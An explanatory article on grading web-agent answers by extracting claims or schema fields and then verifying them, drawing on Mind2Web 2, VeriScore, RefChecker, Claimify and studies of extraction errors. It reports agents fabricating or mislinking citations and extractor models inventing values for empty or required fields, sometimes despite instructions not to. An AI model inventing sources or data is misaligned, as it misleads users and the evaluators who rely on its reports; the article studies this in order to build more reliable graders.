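# Grading web-agent answers by extracting claims and then checking them

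## What a web-agent answer contains and why it is graded in two steps

A web agent is an AI system that searches or browses the web over many steps to answer a user's request. Its answer is free text, usually with links to its sources. People who build or compare these agents need to know how often the answers are right. Checking them by hand is slow, so they often use a *judge model*, a language model that grades another system's output. Many of these graders work in two steps. An *extractor* pulls separate statements or values out of the answer without judging whether they are true. A *verifier* then checks each one separately to determine whether it is correct, or whether a given source supports it.

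### A shopping list as an answer

*Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, for agents that search the web. It opens with a request from a user who has $200 to $600 to spend at IKEA and wants five pieces of white furniture: a two-door wardrobe, a bed frame, a desk, a chair and a floor lamp. The sample answer gives a total of about $334 for five items, then lists them. They include a white twin bed frame at $99.00 and a black desk at $59.99, each with a link.

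Even this short text contains products, colours, sizes, prices, a total and links, with some prose around them. Real answers are longer. When Gou and colleagues tested nine systems between April and June 2025, the average answer length ranged from 160 words for OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a browser, to 3,357 words for Google's Gemini Deep Research.

The simplest automatic grader compares the answer with an *answer key*, a list of expected values written before grading. That works for BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark whose questions may require visiting hundreds of web pages but usually have one short, unambiguous answer. GPT-5.5 scores 90.1% on it, according to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026).

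The IKEA request has no such string. If the shop stocked ten white models of each item, there would be 100,000 possible lists, and many of them might fit the budget. Prices and stock also change, so a list that was right in March may be wrong in June. Searching the answer for required words is no better, because the sample answer contains both "white" and "IKEA" even though its desk is black.

The grader does have the list of requirements in advance. Agents can produce endlessly different answers, but the task's designer knows beforehand what any good answer must satisfy. Gou and colleagues call this the generation-verification asymmetry. Each item must come from IKEA, be white and carry an accurate price. The wardrobe needs two doors, and the total must fall within the budget. With the same three checks for the chair and the lamp as for the bed frame and the desk, there are seventeen yes-or-no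 questions. The sample answer fails the task as a whole but earns 0.4 in partial credit, equivalent to two acceptable items out of five.

### Correctness and attribution

A *claim* is a statement that someone can check on its own, such as "the desk costs $59.99". Graders of web agents assess two properties that are easy to confuse. *Correctness* is whether the answer meets the task's requirements. *Attribution* is whether the cited source supports what the answer says.

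An answer can have good attribution and still fail the task. Suppose the link beside the desk leads to an IKEA page showing a black desk at $59.99. The page supports everything the answer says about the desk, but the user asked for white furniture. Under the same $200–$600 budget, Operator produced a shopping list that came to $1,277.97, which would have failed even with perfect links.

An answer can also be correct without giving the user a way to check it. In a task about finding a fellowship, Operator reached the right page but gave the user a link that differed from the real address by a few words. Any details it copied accurately from the page would be correct, but the user could not confirm them from that link. In another task, Operator listed the birthplaces of Nobel laureates with no links, so the answer fails on attribution even if every birthplace is right.

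A link near a claim doesn't count as a source unless the linked page supports the claim. The annotators' instructions for *Mind2Web 2* give the example of a shop's street address followed by a link to one of its product pages. The product page doesn't give the shop's location, so the address counts as unsourced. Counting the links in an answer would miss this problem, which is one reason to judge attribution claim by claim.

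A correct answer with a bad link should still be penalised, because the user is relying on the agent to read the sources, and the links are the only quick way to check whether it found a claim or made it up. Bad citations were common in 2025. Human annotators checked answers from five systems on 30 tasks. For OpenAI Deep Research, the best system in the study, they found a broken or fabricated link, or a source that did not support the text, in 23% of the tasks. For each of the other four systems the figure was at least 50%.

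Checking attribution does not catch errors in the cited page itself. Gou and colleagues assume that cited pages are truthful and do not grade the credibility of sources, so a false price that a shop published would pass.

The annotators could explain Operator's bad fellowship link because they had its *trace*, the record of an agent's searches, page visits and tool outputs. The automatic grader in *Mind2Web 2* uses the answer text and cited pages instead of traces, so it can also grade commercial products whose inner workings are hidden.

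### Why extraction comes before checking

A designer could instead give one judge model the task, the answer and the answer key, and ask for a grade. That may be fine for a one-fact question. Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *REFCHECKER*, a tool for detecting statements that language models make up, accept whole-response checking in such simple cases. They object to it for long responses, where a single verdict gives the reader little information and can miss an error in one detail, such as the black desk.

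Splitting the work also keeps the answer key away from the extractor, the model that reads the answer. One *Mind2Web 2* task asks for the first commit (a recorded change to a program's code) that added support for a model called LLaVA to a well-known software library. The expected identifier is 44b5506. If an agent swaps two digits and reports 44b5560, a judge model given both strings may record the expected one, and the checking step would miss the error. The grading script for this task reduces this risk by giving the extractor only the task description, the answer and its instructions, and introducing the key only at the checking stage. The extractor could still correct the identifier from memory, because the commit is public and may have been in its training data.

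Each check is also narrow. "Does 44b5560 match 44b5506?" and "Does this page show a white desk?" are much easier questions than "Is this a good answer?" The input shrinks less than the question, though. The verifier's prompt in *Mind2Web 2* still includes the full answer and the task description as context.

Grading in two steps also makes it easier to find out what went wrong. If the desk fails, an auditor can trace the failed check ("white?") to the extracted value ("black") and then to the line in the answer. If that line said "white", the extractor made the mistake. An auditor can't trace the error this way when a single call returns only "fail". People can also answer the same small questions themselves and compare their verdicts with the grader's, as an evaluator did for *Mind2Web 2*.

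These are arguments about design, and a grader with all of these properties can still grade badly. If the extractor misreads the desk's colour, the verifier gets a wrong claim to check, even if it makes no mistakes itself. Hu and colleagues found that checking small claims worked better than checking whole responses, but their experiment varied the size of the unit checked and did not directly compare two calls with one.

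### From biographies to research reports

Researchers first developed this method for long text written by language models, with or without web access. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes two forerunners. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) broke model-written biographies into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checked them against Wikipedia. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) reused FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged, added steps to clarify vague references and drop irrelevant claims, and searched Google for evidence.

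RefChecker, also from 2024, turned each claim into a triplet of two entities and the relation between them, and added a third verdict for claims that the reference text neither confirms nor contradicts. VeriScore criticised FActScore and SAFE for treating every sentence as a set of checkable facts. For example, a language model asked for a simple explanation of why beetroot is red wrote that the pigment betacyanin is like a superhero cape. SAFE extracts this comparison as a claim to verify, while VeriScore leaves it out and keeps the claim that betacyanin makes beetroot red.

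All four measure whether text is factual, not whether it meets the IKEA user's request, so a truthful paragraph about black desks would score well on each of them. FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore also check claims against evidence they retrieve from Wikipedia or a search engine, whereas a test of attribution has to open the links in the answer.

Graders for web agents have since taken two approaches. In the first, someone writes a *schema* for the task before reading any answer. The schema lists the *fields*, or named slots, that the extractor should fill from the text, along with their types. For the desk, the fields might be name, colour, price and link. *Mind2Web 2* takes this approach. In the second, the extractor goes through the whole report and lists every checkable claim, or every claim that comes with a link. This suits open requests, such as an overview of a research field, where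 nobody could list the fields beforehand.

The two families miss different errors. Suppose the answer falsely adds that the desk comes with a 25-year guarantee. If the schema has no field for guarantees, a schema-based grader won't check this claim. A grader that lists all claims would catch it, but has trouble detecting omissions, because an answer that leaves out the wardrobe contains no wardrobe claim to check. VeriScore partly compensates by setting a minimum number of supported claims, but an extra true claim about the lamp counts towards that number as much as the missing claim about the wardrobe would.

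Some systems therefore use both. Xie and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, a recipe for training research agents, compute a reward from two parts. The first, $s_\text{rubric}$, measures how well the response does the task; for tasks with objective requirements it comes from a *Mind2Web 2*-style set of task-specific checks. For the second, $s_\text{fact}$, a grader extracts pairs of facts and links from the response, fetches the pages and labels each citation as supported, unsupported or unknown. The score is the supported share of the citations that received a definite label. The reward is

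$$R = 0.75\, s_\text{rubric} + 0.25\, s_\text{fact}\, s_\text{rubric}.$$

A response that does everything the task asks but has no supported citations scores 0.75. A response that fails the task completely scores zero regardless of its citations, because $s_\text{rubric}$ multiplies both terms.

### Mind2Web 2

The fixed-field family is easiest to study through *Mind2Web 2* because so many details of how it works are public. Its 130 tasks cover areas such as shopping, travel, entertainment and scientific research, and are tedious by design. On a sample of 30 tasks, human participants needed 18 minutes per task on average and opened 110 web pages.

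Every task has its own *rubric tree*, a hierarchy of checks in which yes-or-no results at the bottom combine into one score at the top. The trees average 50 nodes, 34 of them bottom-level checks, and the largest has 603. Each tree has its own Python script, which calls a shared extractor and a shared verifier. Both ran on OpenAI's o4-mini in the original study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted the scripts, and human annotators corrected them in two rounds, the second time against real answers from six systems. Preparing the tasks and scripts, which included fixing the fields in advance, took at least 1,000 hours of human labour.

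*Mind2Web 2* also limits its tasks to ones its method can grade. It excludes vague words such as "good" and values that change by the minute, such as exchange rates, and it allows "cheapest" only where a fixed source determines the answer. Many real requests would break these rules, so a grader that works well on *Mind2Web 2* may not work well on them.

At first, Gou and colleagues released the scripts for only 10 tasks and held back the other 120, partly to stop developers from training agents directly against the graders. According to the dataset's changelog, they released the rest on 23 October 2025 and, on the same day, rewrote several tasks to use relative time ranges instead of fixed dates. Anyone can now audit every script or train agents against it. Scores from before and after that date are not based on exactly the same tasks.

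The original *Mind2Web 2* scores are out of date. In spring 2025 OpenAI Deep Research led with 28% of tasks fully completed, against 54% for humans on the 30-task sample. A year later Xie and colleagues reported 30.7% for their own QUEST-35B, a model with downloadable weights, but their comparison has no *Mind2Web 2* scores for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The leaderboard on OSU NLP Group's *Mind2Web 2* project page has the current standings.

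Newer benchmarks give a better idea of what a grader faces today. On *LifeSearch* (2026), a set of 203 real-life research requests, GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied 63.4% of the weighted requirements in October, and no other system reached 60%. On *EverydayBench* (2026), which covers everyday digital work, the best agents passed 54.55% of tasks in November. To pass, a result must score at least 85% overall and no lower than 3 on any component, so an otherwise good result can fail because of one weak part. These percentages are not comparable with each other or with BrowseComp's 90.1%. Still, even the best agents regularly return partly correct answers, and a grader has to find the parts that are wrong.

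## Extracting the fields a task asks for

Someone who knows the task writes the schema, and the extractor fills it from the answer. For the IKEA request, the extractor could fill in one record per piece of furniture.

*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for pulling data out of business documents, gives each field in a schema a name, a type and a short description of what belongs in it. The system has to return *null* when a document has no value for a field. *Mind2Web 2* works in much the same way. Its scripts declare the fields with Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared types, and the extractor returns them as JSON, a text format for named values.

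Null values matter more in a grader than in most other software, because a missing value can be a fault in the answer being graded. If an answer leaves out the desk's price, the grader can detect the omission only if the extractor leaves the price field null. If the extractor fills in a plausible $59.99 instead, the agent gets credit for a price it never reported.

### The extractor's prompt

*Mind2Web 2* uses one general extractor prompt. Each call adds the task description, the full answer, an instruction for the particular extraction and sometimes extra guidance. Gou and colleagues wrote four general rules and three rules for links, each of which guards against a different error.

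The extractor must not add, omit or invent information. If an answer names four authors of a program change and the extractor adds a fifth from its training data, it would produce a *false pass*, a bad claim that the grader accepts. Skipping one of the four would produce a *false fail*, a good claim that the grader rejects. Omission is a particular risk with long lists. Zhang and colleagues found that general-purpose models often cut them short, with Gemini 3.5 Flash scoring 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those over fifty. Most web-agent answers are closer to the short documents, so omission is mainly a risk in tasks that ask for dozens of items.

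The extractor must also copy values exactly as they appear in the answer, so that it doesn't correct mistakes such as the swapped digits in 44b5560. Gou and colleagues show an example from the human study for *Mind2Web 2*, in which one participant gave the surname of the architect Liu Jiakun as "Lia". A language model could easily correct that spelling while copying the name, and the error would never reach the grader.

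If the answer lacks a required value, the extractor must return null rather than a guess or placeholder text. The published script for the LLaVA task tests whether a commit ID exists by checking that the field contains some text. A placeholder such as "Not provided" would pass that test, although it would fail the later comparison with the right ID.

The extractor also gets the task description and may use common sense to interpret the answer. An answer about LLaVA might mention three program changes before settling on one, and without the task description the extractor could pick a different one from the one the user wanted. The last general rule is to follow any additional instructions. These let a script's author handle a quirk of one task, such as two dates that both look relevant, without rewriting the shared prompt.

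The extractor may only take links that appear in the answer. Otherwise it could supply a source that the agent forgot, because many addresses are easy to guess. For example, anyone who knows a GitHub repository and a commit ID can write the address of the commit page. Agents also guess addresses. Operator once made up three links that followed the address patterns of Federal Reserve speeches and Reuters articles. The extractor should copy such links as they are, and the next step should find that the pages don't exist.

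The extractor must ignore obviously malformed links so that the verifier doesn't try to open text that isn't an address. If a link lacks `http://` or `https://`, the extractor adds `http://` so that a good address doesn't fail because the agent omitted the prefix.

### Conflicts between the rules

The task description can contain some of the values that the extractor is supposed to find in the answer. This is a small problem for the LLaVA task, because its description contains neither the commit ID nor the date. The IKEA request, however, includes "white" and "two-door", which the grader will check. Suppose an answer lists a floor lamp at $24.99 without giving its colour. Because the extractor is given the request for white furniture, it could infer that the lamp is white. If it returns "white", the grader compares the user's requirement with itself. Checking the product page could still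 reveal that the lamp is black, but the extracted fields would no longer show that the answer never gave a colour.

Gou and colleagues try to prevent this by adding an instruction that the final result must come from the answer text. They don't report how reliably the extractor follows it. A designer concerned about this could replace the task description with a neutral one, such as "a list of furniture with prices". The extractor would then have less context for interpreting ambiguous answers, but it couldn't copy the task's requirements.

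Ignoring malformed links can hide an agent's error. Gou and colleagues had human annotators label an expired, badly formatted or fabricated link as *invalid attribution*, and the absence of a link as *missing attribution*. If the extractor drops a badly formatted link, the two errors look the same in the extracted data. In the LLaVA script, the check described as "Commit ID is provided in the answer" also requires at least one source link, so an answer with the right ID and a single malformed link fails as if the ID were missing. If the answer also has a working link, the extractor drops the malformed one and the agent isn't penalized. It would be safer to copy everything that looks like a link into one field and use ordinary code to check which entries are valid.

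Adding `http://` to a link breaks the rule about copying values exactly, but it rarely does harm. It matters mostly when someone checks the extractor by searching for its output in the answer, because the changed link won't be there.

### The LLaVA task from answer to JSON

The user wants the ID and date of the commit that added LLaVA to Hugging Face's `transformers` library, and a list of everyone who contributed. For each contributor, the answer should include a link to their GitHub profile and the full name shown there.

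The script defines these fields:

| Record | Field | Type | Description in the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | `commit_id` | text or null | Short commit ID (7 characters) |
| Commit | `date` | text or null | Date of the commit |
| Commit | `source_urls` | list, may be empty | Source URLs for commit verification |
| Author | `name` | text or null | Author name as provided in the answer |
| Author | `profile_url` | text or null | GitHub profile page URL |
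| Author | `real_name_from_profile` | text or null | Real name extracted from profile page |

Even the date is plain text. A date type would force the extractor to convert "7 December 2023" into a standard format, and in doing so it could introduce a mistake or correct one in the answer. The script leaves format differences to the later comparison. Zhang and colleagues do the same in their benchmark, where the scoring code standardises dates and spaces after extraction.

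The commit and the authors go through separate extraction calls, each with a small schema. Some evidence supports keeping schemas small. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated benchmark with the same name, tested six models on schemas of different sizes. On a 13-field schema for credit agreements, the four models that could open the files got 81% to 87% of the fields right. On a 369-field schema for company filings, no model returned valid JSON for any of the seven documents. The larger schema also required much longer output, so the number of fields may not be the whole cause. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and newer ones can probably handle larger schemas.

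Here is an invented answer to the LLaVA task, with placeholder addresses:

> Commit 44b5506 (`github.example/transformers/commit/44b5506`) added LLaVA support on December 7, 2023. Its authors were Younes B (`https://github.example/younes`), Arthur (profile name Arthur Zucker, `https://github.example/arthur`), Shauray Singh (`https://github.example/shauray`) and Haotian Liu.

A careful extractor would return this for the commit:

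```json
{
  "commit_id": "44b5506",
  "date": "December 7, 2023",
  "source_urls": [
    "http://github.example/transformers/commit/44b5506"
  ]
}
```

and this for the authors:

```json
{
  "authors": [
    {
      "name": "Younes B",
      "profile_url": "https://github.example/younes",
      "real_name_from_profile": null
    },
    {
      "name": "Arthur",
      "profile_url": "https://github.example/arthur",
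      "real_name_from_profile": "Arthur Zucker"
    },
    {
      "name": "Shauray Singh",
      "profile_url": "https://github.example/shauray",
      "real_name_from_profile": null
    },
    {
      "name": "Haotian Liu",
      "profile_url": null,
      "real_name_from_profile": null
    }
  ]
}
```

The extractor added `http://` to the commit link. Haotian Liu has no profile link, so that field is null. The profile-name field is also null for three authors, because the answer doesn't include the names shown on their profiles. Another extractor might reasonably copy "Younes B" into both name fields, since the user asked for profile names and the agent was presumably trying to supply them. The schema doesn't specify which reading is right.

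The answer omits the fifth author, Lysandre Debut, but the JSON doesn't show this because a null can only mark an empty field in a record that exists. The script therefore takes the first five authors and, if there are fewer, adds empty records to make five. How those empty records affect the score is a separate decision.

The JSON also doesn't show why a field is null. Every text field defaults to null, so a field that the extractor omitted looks the same as one it explicitly set to null. Ferguson and colleagues use separate states for these two cases in their own scoring. An auditor would want that distinction because an omitted field points to a fault in the extractor, while a correct null points to a gap in the answer.

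Only the later checks use the answer key. The script defines it near the top and registers it with the evaluation software before extraction starts, but the extractor's prompt has no slot for it. Someone auditing another script should check that no field description or additional instruction contains the key, for example as a sample commit ID.

### When extractors fill empty fields

The type of a field can push a model to make something up. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave 13 models questions that the input couldn't answer and varied only the reply format. One input was a social-media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of the replies. The model had to describe how people had reacted in one of three formats: ordinary prose, JSON that allowed null or "insufficient evidence", or JSON with required fields and no way to decline to answer.

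GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in all 40 trials when the JSON fields were required. It invented one in 2% of trials when it answered in prose, and in none when the JSON allowed an empty value. All nine open-weight models also invented a reaction every time the fields were required. Claude Haiku 4.5 never did, but only because it refused to fill in the form.

Allowing null helped some models much more than others:

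| Model | Prose | JSON, empty values allowed | JSON, fields required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

For Sonnet the format hardly mattered. It described the imaginary crowd in nearly every trial, even in prose.

Instructions didn't reliably make up for a bad schema. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and then gave them the required fields. Four ignored the instruction and kept inventing values, though this part had only ten trials per model. So a rule like "do not invent any information" is weak protection if the schema doesn't allow missing values. The LLaVA schema avoids this conflict because every text field can be null.

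In a second set of tests, Usman gave GPT-5.5 a support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed. The model chose a customer sentiment from the required list in all 20 trials, but it never invented a customer quotation for the required free-text field, instead writing something like "no quote available". For a web-agent grader, this is a reason to prefer a text field for the colour over a yes-or-no field called `is_white`. The yes-or-no field forces the extractor to answer yes or no, and it also makes the extractor do the verifier's job of judging whether the colour is white.

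Usman's inputs are synthetic, and sentiment is more open to interpretation than a price or a commit ID, so the exact rates probably don't carry over to *Mind2Web 2*. But the format has such a large effect on GPT-5.5 that making an extractor's fields required seems a needless risk.

A field's description can also mislead the extractor. In the LLaVA schema, `real_name_from_profile` is described as "Real name extracted from profile page", but the extractor is given only the answer. The instruction for that call is more precise and specifies the name that the answer says is on the profile page. A model that follows the description instead could supply the name from memory. This would affect the grade, because the script checks the profile name instead of the ordinary name whenever both are available.

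Zhang and colleagues find unclear field descriptions by running several extraction systems on the same documents and examining the disagreements. If more than one reading of a field is defensible, they attribute the disagreement to the schema and rewrite the description, adding aliases, format requirements or a warning about similar values. The two name fields for LLaVA would be good candidates for this.

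Examples may have a similar effect, because they show the model what a filled field looks like. None of these studies isolates the effect of examples in a prompt. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a review of research published up to 2024, reports the related finding that models fine-tuned on reports of randomised trials made up trial details when given papers that weren't about trials. If every example in an extractor's prompt has all its fields filled, it seems wise to add one with a null.

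Automatic retries can add to the pressure to fill in a missing value. If the model's output doesn't fit the Pydantic schema, the pipeline in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) asks again up to three times, including the error message in each new request. This is a sensible way to repair broken JSON, but if a field is required, a correct null would be reported as an error, and the easiest way for the model to fix it would be to invent a value.

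Few studies directly measure how often models fill in absent fields, and none of those below used a web agent's answer. The largest, *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026), had four models transcribe 200 Indian prescriptions, which were difficult mainly because of the handwriting. Each model read every prescription three times, encountering about 11,215 blank fields in total. GPT-5.6 filled 7% of them, Muse Spark 1.2 filled 9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro filled 17% and Claude Opus 5 filled 21%.

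The same models left 11% to 14% of the clearly legible fields empty. Both errors matter for grading, because an invented value can cause a false pass and a skipped value can cause a false fail. The models that filled the most blanks also attempted hard-to-read handwriting most often, so telling an extractor to be more cautious may just replace invented values with skipped ones. Clean answer text should be easier to read than handwriting, so these percentages are more useful as a warning than as an estimate of error rates in grading.

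Typed text can give much lower rates. In *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, a study of breast cancer reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 21 false positives in 864 cases, or 2.4%, typically where the wording was vague. The 864 cases include fields that were present, so the model must have filled a higher share of the absent ones. *The impact of fine tuning in LLaMA on hallucinations* (2025) reports that LLaMA-2 7B did very poorly on legal passages that lacked the requested names and facts, but that model is old and small, so the result is weak evidence about current extractors. Anyone building a grader would learn more by deleting a few values from real answers and counting how often their own extractor still returns a value for those fields.

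### Catching invented values

A nullable field lets the model indicate that it has no supported value to report, but it doesn't show whether the model chose correctly between a value and null. Models may also leave the null option unused. Usman tested five open-weight models with constrained decoding, in which the software only permits output that fits the schema. The models could always answer "insufficient evidence" or null, but in 40 trials per model, none did so for the sentiment, the themes or the sample reaction.

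The way to detect an invented value that takes the least compute is to search for it in the answer. If the extractor returns "Lysandre Debut" and the sample answer doesn't contain that name, ordinary code can flag it without another call to a language model. The published LLaVA script doesn't include this check, although the check would suit a prompt that requires exact copying.

The comparison has to allow for harmless changes, such as the `http://` that the extractor added to the commit link. The developer notes by Gou and colleagues list other differences that make links hard to match: tracking parameters, a `www` prefix, different character encodings and a slash at the end. Code should collect the complete links from the answer, put them into a standard form and compare whole addresses. A substring search could match the wrong link, because `github.example/arthur` also occurs inside `github.example/arthur-smith`,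 which could be someone else's profile.

A string match also doesn't check where in the answer a value came from. If the answer lists a white bed frame and a lamp of unknown colour, a match would accept "white" for the lamp because the word appears in the text. The problem is subtler with commit IDs. An agent might mistype an ID as 44b5560 but link to the right page, whose address contains 44b5506. If the extractor corrects the typo, a match would accept the corrected ID because it appears in the link.

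A designer can get around this by making the extractor return a short verbatim quotation with each value. Code then checks that the quotation is in the answer and that the value is in the quotation. For the lamp, the extractor would need a passage that connects the lamp with "white", and the answer has none. The code has to check the quotation because the model can still choose an irrelevant one or make one up, as the open-weight models did when Usman required a sample reaction. *Natural language processing-driven knowledge graphs for transformative public health intelligence* recommends citing specific passages for medical records, but as a way to manage the risk of invention rather than remove it.

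The safeguards differ mainly in the errors they can detect:

| Extractor's error | Nullable field | Value must be in the answer | Value must be in a quotation from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds Lysandre Debut | allows null, detects nothing | detects it | detects it |
| Calls the lamp white because the bed frame is | allows null, detects nothing | misses it | detects it if the quotation must concern the lamp |
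| Corrects 44b5560 in the text, with 44b5506 in the link | no help | misses it | detects it if the quotation must come from the sentence |
| Leaves out Haotian Liu | no help | misses it | misses it |

Quotations make the output longer, and an extractor may not find a single passage to quote when the answer spreads a value over two sentences. They are probably still worth including for names, identifiers and any field whose expected value is already in the task description. For links, comparing whole addresses is simpler, although it won't reveal whether the extractor assigned Shauray Singh's link to Haotian Liu.

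None of this finds an omitted author, but a second extraction might. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) describes a system in which one call fills every field and another lists the values it finds in the document, without having to fill each field. A value that only the first call returns gets a lower confidence score, because that call may have returned it only to fill the field. The same comparison could also find values that the first call missed. It requires a second model call, and two calls to the same model may make the same mistake.

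The probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in its output are a weaker signal. In the legal study, no minimum probability separated right extractions from wrong ones, because some correct values had very low probabilities and some wrong values had high ones.

### How the scripts are made

For each first draft, Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the task description, the principles for designing the checks, documentation for the shared extractor and verifier, and examples of common mistakes.

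In the first round of debugging, the software automatically ran each script on an answer from OpenAI Deep Research and sent any error messages back to the model until the script ran without errors. It skipped the real checks and treated each one as passed, so this round could find code that crashes but not a misleading field description or a check that accepts the wrong thing. In the second round, the model reviewed its script several times against a checklist that covered logic, completeness and overlooked cases. Gou and colleagues found both rounds indispensable because the first drafts often needed several revisions.

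*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) provides further evidence that first drafts of this kind are poor. In that study, models wrote small Python programs to judge whether an output was correct, then improved them using labelled examples. The programs were scored with F1, which is reported here out of 100 and falls when they accept bad outputs or reject good ones. For GPT-5.4 on a function-calling benchmark, F1 rose from 30.1 for the first draft to 85.1 after revision. But the revised programs had been tuned to one model's outputs, and on another model's outputs both versions scored 49.7.

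The same thing could happen to a grading script if people kept adjusting it to fit a handful of answers. Gou and colleagues took some precautions against this in their two rounds of human correction. In the first, trained annotators read each script and checked whether its prompts and criteria matched the task. In the second, they ran it on six real answers, one from each of six randomly chosen systems, and looked for mistakes in the results. They were told to fix only critical errors and not to tailor the script to those answers. Gou and colleagues kept the remaining answers out of this process so they could later test the finished scripts on them.

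The second round often led to changes in the extractor's instructions, even though each script had already been through automatic debugging and a human review. Real answers contain wordings and layouts that the script's author didn't expect, and some problems only show up when the extractor runs on them.

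## Extracting every claim from a long report

An open request, such as an overview of e-bikes for cold climates, comes with no schema to follow. The extractor has to decide which statements count as claims, how finely to split them, and how much context each one needs for a verifier to understand it without reading the report.

### Splitting one sentence

Suppose a report contains this invented passage, with a placeholder address:

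> The Corvo 500 e-bike went on sale in March 2025. The Halden Institute tested it that November. At −10 °C, it lost about 30% of its range and needed six hours to charge (`halden.example/corvo-500`).

The last sentence states two facts, and one could be wrong while the other is right. A good extractor separates them:

- In the Halden Institute's November 2025 test, the Corvo 500 e-bike lost about 30% of its range at −10 °C.
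- In the Halden Institute's November 2025 test, the Corvo 500 e-bike needed six hours to charge at −10 °C.

Both claims repeat the tester, the date and the temperature. That would be tiresome in a report, but a verifier may see only one of them. Here are three bad versions:

| Extracted claim | Problem |
|---|---|
| The Corvo 500 e-bike lost about 30% of its range. | The temperature is missing, so the claim is now about any ride. |
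| It needed six hours to charge at −10 °C. | "It" could be any e-bike. |
| The Corvo 500's 500 Wh battery needed six hours to charge at −10 °C. | The extractor guessed the battery's capacity from the product name. |

The stray pronoun is easy to notice, but the other two errors look like good claims until someone compares them with the report.

Splitting a claim into smaller ones has no obvious stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a claim that California and New York banned plastic bags. It splits naturally into one claim per state, but an extractor could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists".

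SAFE often splits text into too many claims. From one remark about Longwood House, it extracted four: that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. If only the last is false, the other three still pass.

Splitting a sentence too finely can also lose part of its meaning. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's wins at a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. An extractor can turn the wins and the reputation into separate claims, but confirming both doesn't show that the wins strengthened his reputation.

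### VeriScore and RefChecker

For the first decision, VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. Song and colleagues define such a claim as a single event or state, with the details, such as time and place, that identify it. They prompt the model to skip advice, fiction and opinions. They call this a working definition because it doesn't settle whether the Chuck Norris sentence describes one state or several.

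VeriScore uses a sliding window to resolve pronouns. The model extracts claims from one marked sentence at a time, but it also sees the user's question, up to three sentences before the marked one, and up to one after it. In the e-bike passage, that is enough context to identify what "it" refers to. The window makes extraction slow, though. One of VeriScore's fine-tuned models took about four hours to process 400 responses on a single graphics card.

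Three people compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's on 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their 360 judgements. The test favoured VeriScore somewhat, because they were told to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which VeriScore was designed to produce. Song and colleagues also ran SAFE without its final relevance check to save time and money.

RefChecker controls the size of a claim by writing it as a triplet, such as (Corvo 500, needed to charge, six hours). Triplets leave little room for overlapping claims like those about Longwood House, but they have no natural place for the temperature or the date. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022.

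They measured their extractors with GPT-4 Turbo, which marked each triplet as faithful to the response or not and added any that were missing. Precision is the share of extracted triplets that were faithful, and recall is the share of all the triplets that the extractor should have found:

| Extractor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.4% | 88.6% |
| Claude 2 | 89.8% | 86.6% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 90.5% | 84.8% |
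| Mixtral 8x7B | 86.7% | 80.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 82.2% | 68.2% |

Every extractor left out more claims than it got wrong. The fine-tuned Mistral model did nearly as well as Claude 2 and took a quarter of the time per response, so even in 2024 claim extraction didn't require the largest models. GPT-4's narrow lead may not be real, since a closely related model did the scoring. On the 30 responses that people also checked, Claude 2 was slightly ahead.

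### Claimify, stage by stage

Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson developed at Microsoft Research, divides the work among three calls to a language model. Ordinary code first splits the answer into sentences and collects the sentences around each one as context. In their experiments, each call included the five sentences before the one being processed, and the first call also included the five after it.

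The first call, *selection*, checks whether the sentence contains anything verifiable and removes the rest. For example, one answer included the claim that an explosion can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds", up to 600 rotations per second. Claimify kept the number and dropped "mind blowing". It discards a sentence that only gives advice, speculates, or introduces a list. The model makes this decision three times, and the sentence moves to the next step if the model finds verifiable content at least twice.

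Claimify's selection prompt has a rule that suits web agents poorly: a sentence about a lack of information is treated as containing no verifiable proposition. An agent might write that the Halden Institute published no figures for −20 °C when a table on the institute's page gives them. This factual error could matter to the user, but Claimify would probably never pass the claim to the verifier. Designers who adapt the prompt should consider removing the rule.

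In the second call, *disambiguation*, the model identifies words with an unclear reference and sentences whose grammar allows more than one reading. It then checks whether readers who saw the question and the context would probably agree on the meaning. If so, it rewrites the sentence to make that meaning explicit. For example, "it" in the e-bike passage becomes "the Corvo 500 e-bike".

If readers would probably disagree about what a sentence means, Claimify extracts nothing from it. Suppose the passage said that the institute had tested two e-bikes, the Corvo 500 and a rival, and then that "it" lost 30% of its range. Earlier methods would ignore the ambiguity or pick one of the bikes. Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated". Its prompt still accepts phrases that are imprecise but have only one meaning, such as "involved in the early days".

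In the third call, *decomposition*, the model splits the clarified sentence into claims. The prompt includes a warning that each fact-checker will get only one claim, without the question, the context or the other claims, and an instruction to keep track of who said what. If a report describes John as highlighting the importance of transparent communication, the claim has to be about what John highlights, because "Transparent communication is important" would be a different claim.

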